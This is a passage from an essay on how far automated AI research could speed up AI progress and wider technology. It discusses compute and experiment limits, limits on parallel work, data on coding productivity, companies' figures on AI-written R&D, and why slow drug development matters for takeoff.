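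Neither estimate is very reliable, so splitting the difference wouldn't be either. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on how much compute the companies used for research. They assumed it was always one third of the compute used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of frontier-sized experiments is the same for every company in every year, so the data can't show what happens when it changes. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" for this reason.

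Their theory is more useful than their estimates. They show that if ρ is negative and compute is fixed, an explosion can't happen unless improvements get easier to find as technology advances, which they consider implausible. If ρ is exactly 0 and compute has half the weight, an explosion requires r to exceed 2 instead of 1, and none of Ho and Whitfill's three central estimates is above 2. But if better algorithms also reduce the compute that the necessary experiments require, both inputs grow together and the threshold goes back to 1.

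Much depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. Whitfill and Wu represent this with a number, x, which is 1,000 if researchers can learn what they need from a run a thousandth of frontier size. A fixed x doesn't help in the long run, but if AI researchers could raise x from 100 to 1,000, the same chips would provide ten times as many useful experiments. Raising x is the AI version of improving predictive validity, and here too it may be worth more than adding researchers. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed, because researchers can sometimes extrapolate from very small runs already, but nobody knows how far this will work as models grow.

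The AI researchers also need chips to run. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a company shouldn't run any copies of an AI researcher unless its ideas are better than the best people's, because every copy takes compute away from experiments. That seems too strong. Chan and colleagues estimate that the chips OpenAI uses to run its models could support the equivalent of about 20 million top researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if an expert-level system needed no more compute than today's systems. One percent of those chips would support the equivalent of about 200,000, far more researchers than any AI company employs.

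### Limits to working in parallel

Even with unlimited chips, some work has to be done in sequence. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, imagines a robot factory that hires a vast number of engineers. However many it hires, it won't double its productivity in ten minutes, because the engineers have to identify improvements, install them, test them and then repeat the process. The usual growth equations have no such limit.

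Trammell sees two limits of this kind in AI research. Some calculations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make each one finish sooner. Researchers also have to divide up the work without repeating it, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. AI systems should be good at sharing results, since they can copy their entire working memory. But copies of today's models tend to make the same mistakes, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

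Better tools can raise the limit, so the outcome depends on how quickly they improve. If they keep up with the growth in research labour, an explosion happens as the usual equations predict. If they improve more slowly than research labour but still faster than technology as a whole, it happens later. If they improve more slowly still, progress may become faster without continuing to accelerate. Nobody has measured which of these is true. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when extra agents stop helping. This would be far easier than any comparable experiment on drug research.

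Training runs are probably the most important of these delays. In the scenario where a year's progress takes five weeks, a three-month training run would take as long as two and a half years' progress. The explosion could continue only if companies shortened the runs or kept improving models without retraining them from scratch. Both are possible, and companies already do some improvement without full retraining, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either can go.

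### More code, but how much more software?

Programming is where AI labour is already most plentiful, so it offers an early test. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. At one firm, the number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) doubled (He et al., 2026), but that doesn't mean customers got twice as much useful software.

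If the two figures from Demirer, Musolff and Yang describe the same work, coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent. Amdahl's law gives this result if coding is about 36% of the work behind a release and the other 64% takes as long as before. That other work could include deciding what to build, reviewing code and fixing what breaks. This resembles the screening boom in drug research, but programmers' bottlenecks are much easier to automate than a Phase 3 trial because an AI system can review and test code on a computer.

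AI companies' own figures are more dramatic. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of the code it approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reports that the share of its R&D work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI says practically every part of the company uses AI assistance, although GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that its experienced researchers can do in hours or days.

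These figures come from the companies themselves and mostly measure how much work AI does. They don't show how much faster AI is improving. If AI did 26% of the work in no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Tadepalli adds that each company publishes different statistics, and it isn't clear that these are the ones we need.

Chan and colleagues conclude that AI hasn't yet raised research productivity enough to set off an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. The paper's 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who know more than outsiders about what happens inside the companies but work for firms trying to automate AI research. Davidson is also an author, so the paper isn't fully independent support for his view.

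### What slow medicine implies for takeoff

Even if the sceptics are right about medicine, and new drugs still take ten years in a world full of AI scientists, this would be very weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, which could happen inside data centres without trials on patients. Compute, training time and the limits on parallel work could still prevent one, but we have to judge those from evidence about AI research.

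Slow progress in medicine is better evidence about a technology explosion, which is a large and sustained increase in the rate of general technological progress, driven by AI research labour. Many technologies need physical experiments, as drugs do. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because people would still have to run experiments, set up supplies of specialised materials and comply with regulations. AI could therefore become superhuman within a few years, a fast takeoff by that measure, while hospitals and power stations change gradually.

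MacAskill and Moorhouse, who expect a technology explosion, have two replies to the argument from slow fields. The first is that if nine fields out of ten speed up enormously and medicine doesn't, technology as a whole still advances much faster. This reply works well for medicine because few other fields need new drugs. Engineers, for example, can develop a better battery without a cure for Alzheimer's.

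Jones gives a reason to think the average will still disappoint. People want many different things, and as some become very cheap, they spend more of their time and money on the rest. Suppose an economy splits its working hours equally between two kinds of goods, and productivity then rises 100-fold for one and doubles for the other. If people want the two in fixed proportions, making the same goods as before now takes 0.5/100 + 0.5/2, or 25.5%, of the original hours. Overall productivity has risen about fourfold, while the simple average of the two gains is 51-fold. About 98% of working hours now go to the goods whose productivity only doubled.

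Fixed proportions are the worst case. In reality, people would partly switch to whatever had become cheap, and inventors would look for fast-improving substitutes for slow-improving goods. Even so, the reply only shows that one slow field can't stop a technology explosion. If half the economy is slow, it can hold back most of the gain.

The reply is weakest where a slow field supplies something that the others can't do without. For example, if AI research runs out of improvements it can make with existing computer chips, it will have to wait for new ones, and however good AI systems are at design, a chip factory takes years to build. Similarly, a new aircraft might need an alloy that has to go through a two-year durability test. AI might finish the rest of the design in a week, but the aircraft would still be two years away unless an existing alloy was good enough.

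MacAskill and Moorhouse's second reply is that abundant labour would make scarce experiments more informative. Thousands of AI scientists for every laboratory could plan each experiment far more carefully and analyse the results more thoroughly. This is plausible, and drug research offers some support. The early CAR-T researchers learned a great deal from trials with fewer than ten patients because they measured so much.

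But better planning saves experiments more easily than it saves time. Suppose a field runs 100 year-long experiments each year, and ten turn out to be useful. Perfect planning could make all 100 useful, a tenfold gain. Even then, a problem that requires five experiments, each depending on the last, would take five years. Planning shortens that time only if it makes some of the five unnecessary or lets researchers run them at the same time.

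Slow drug development could also make a fast takeoff more dangerous. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. If AI capabilities rise quickly and drug development stays slow, a malicious group could design a new virus long before a vaccine was ready.
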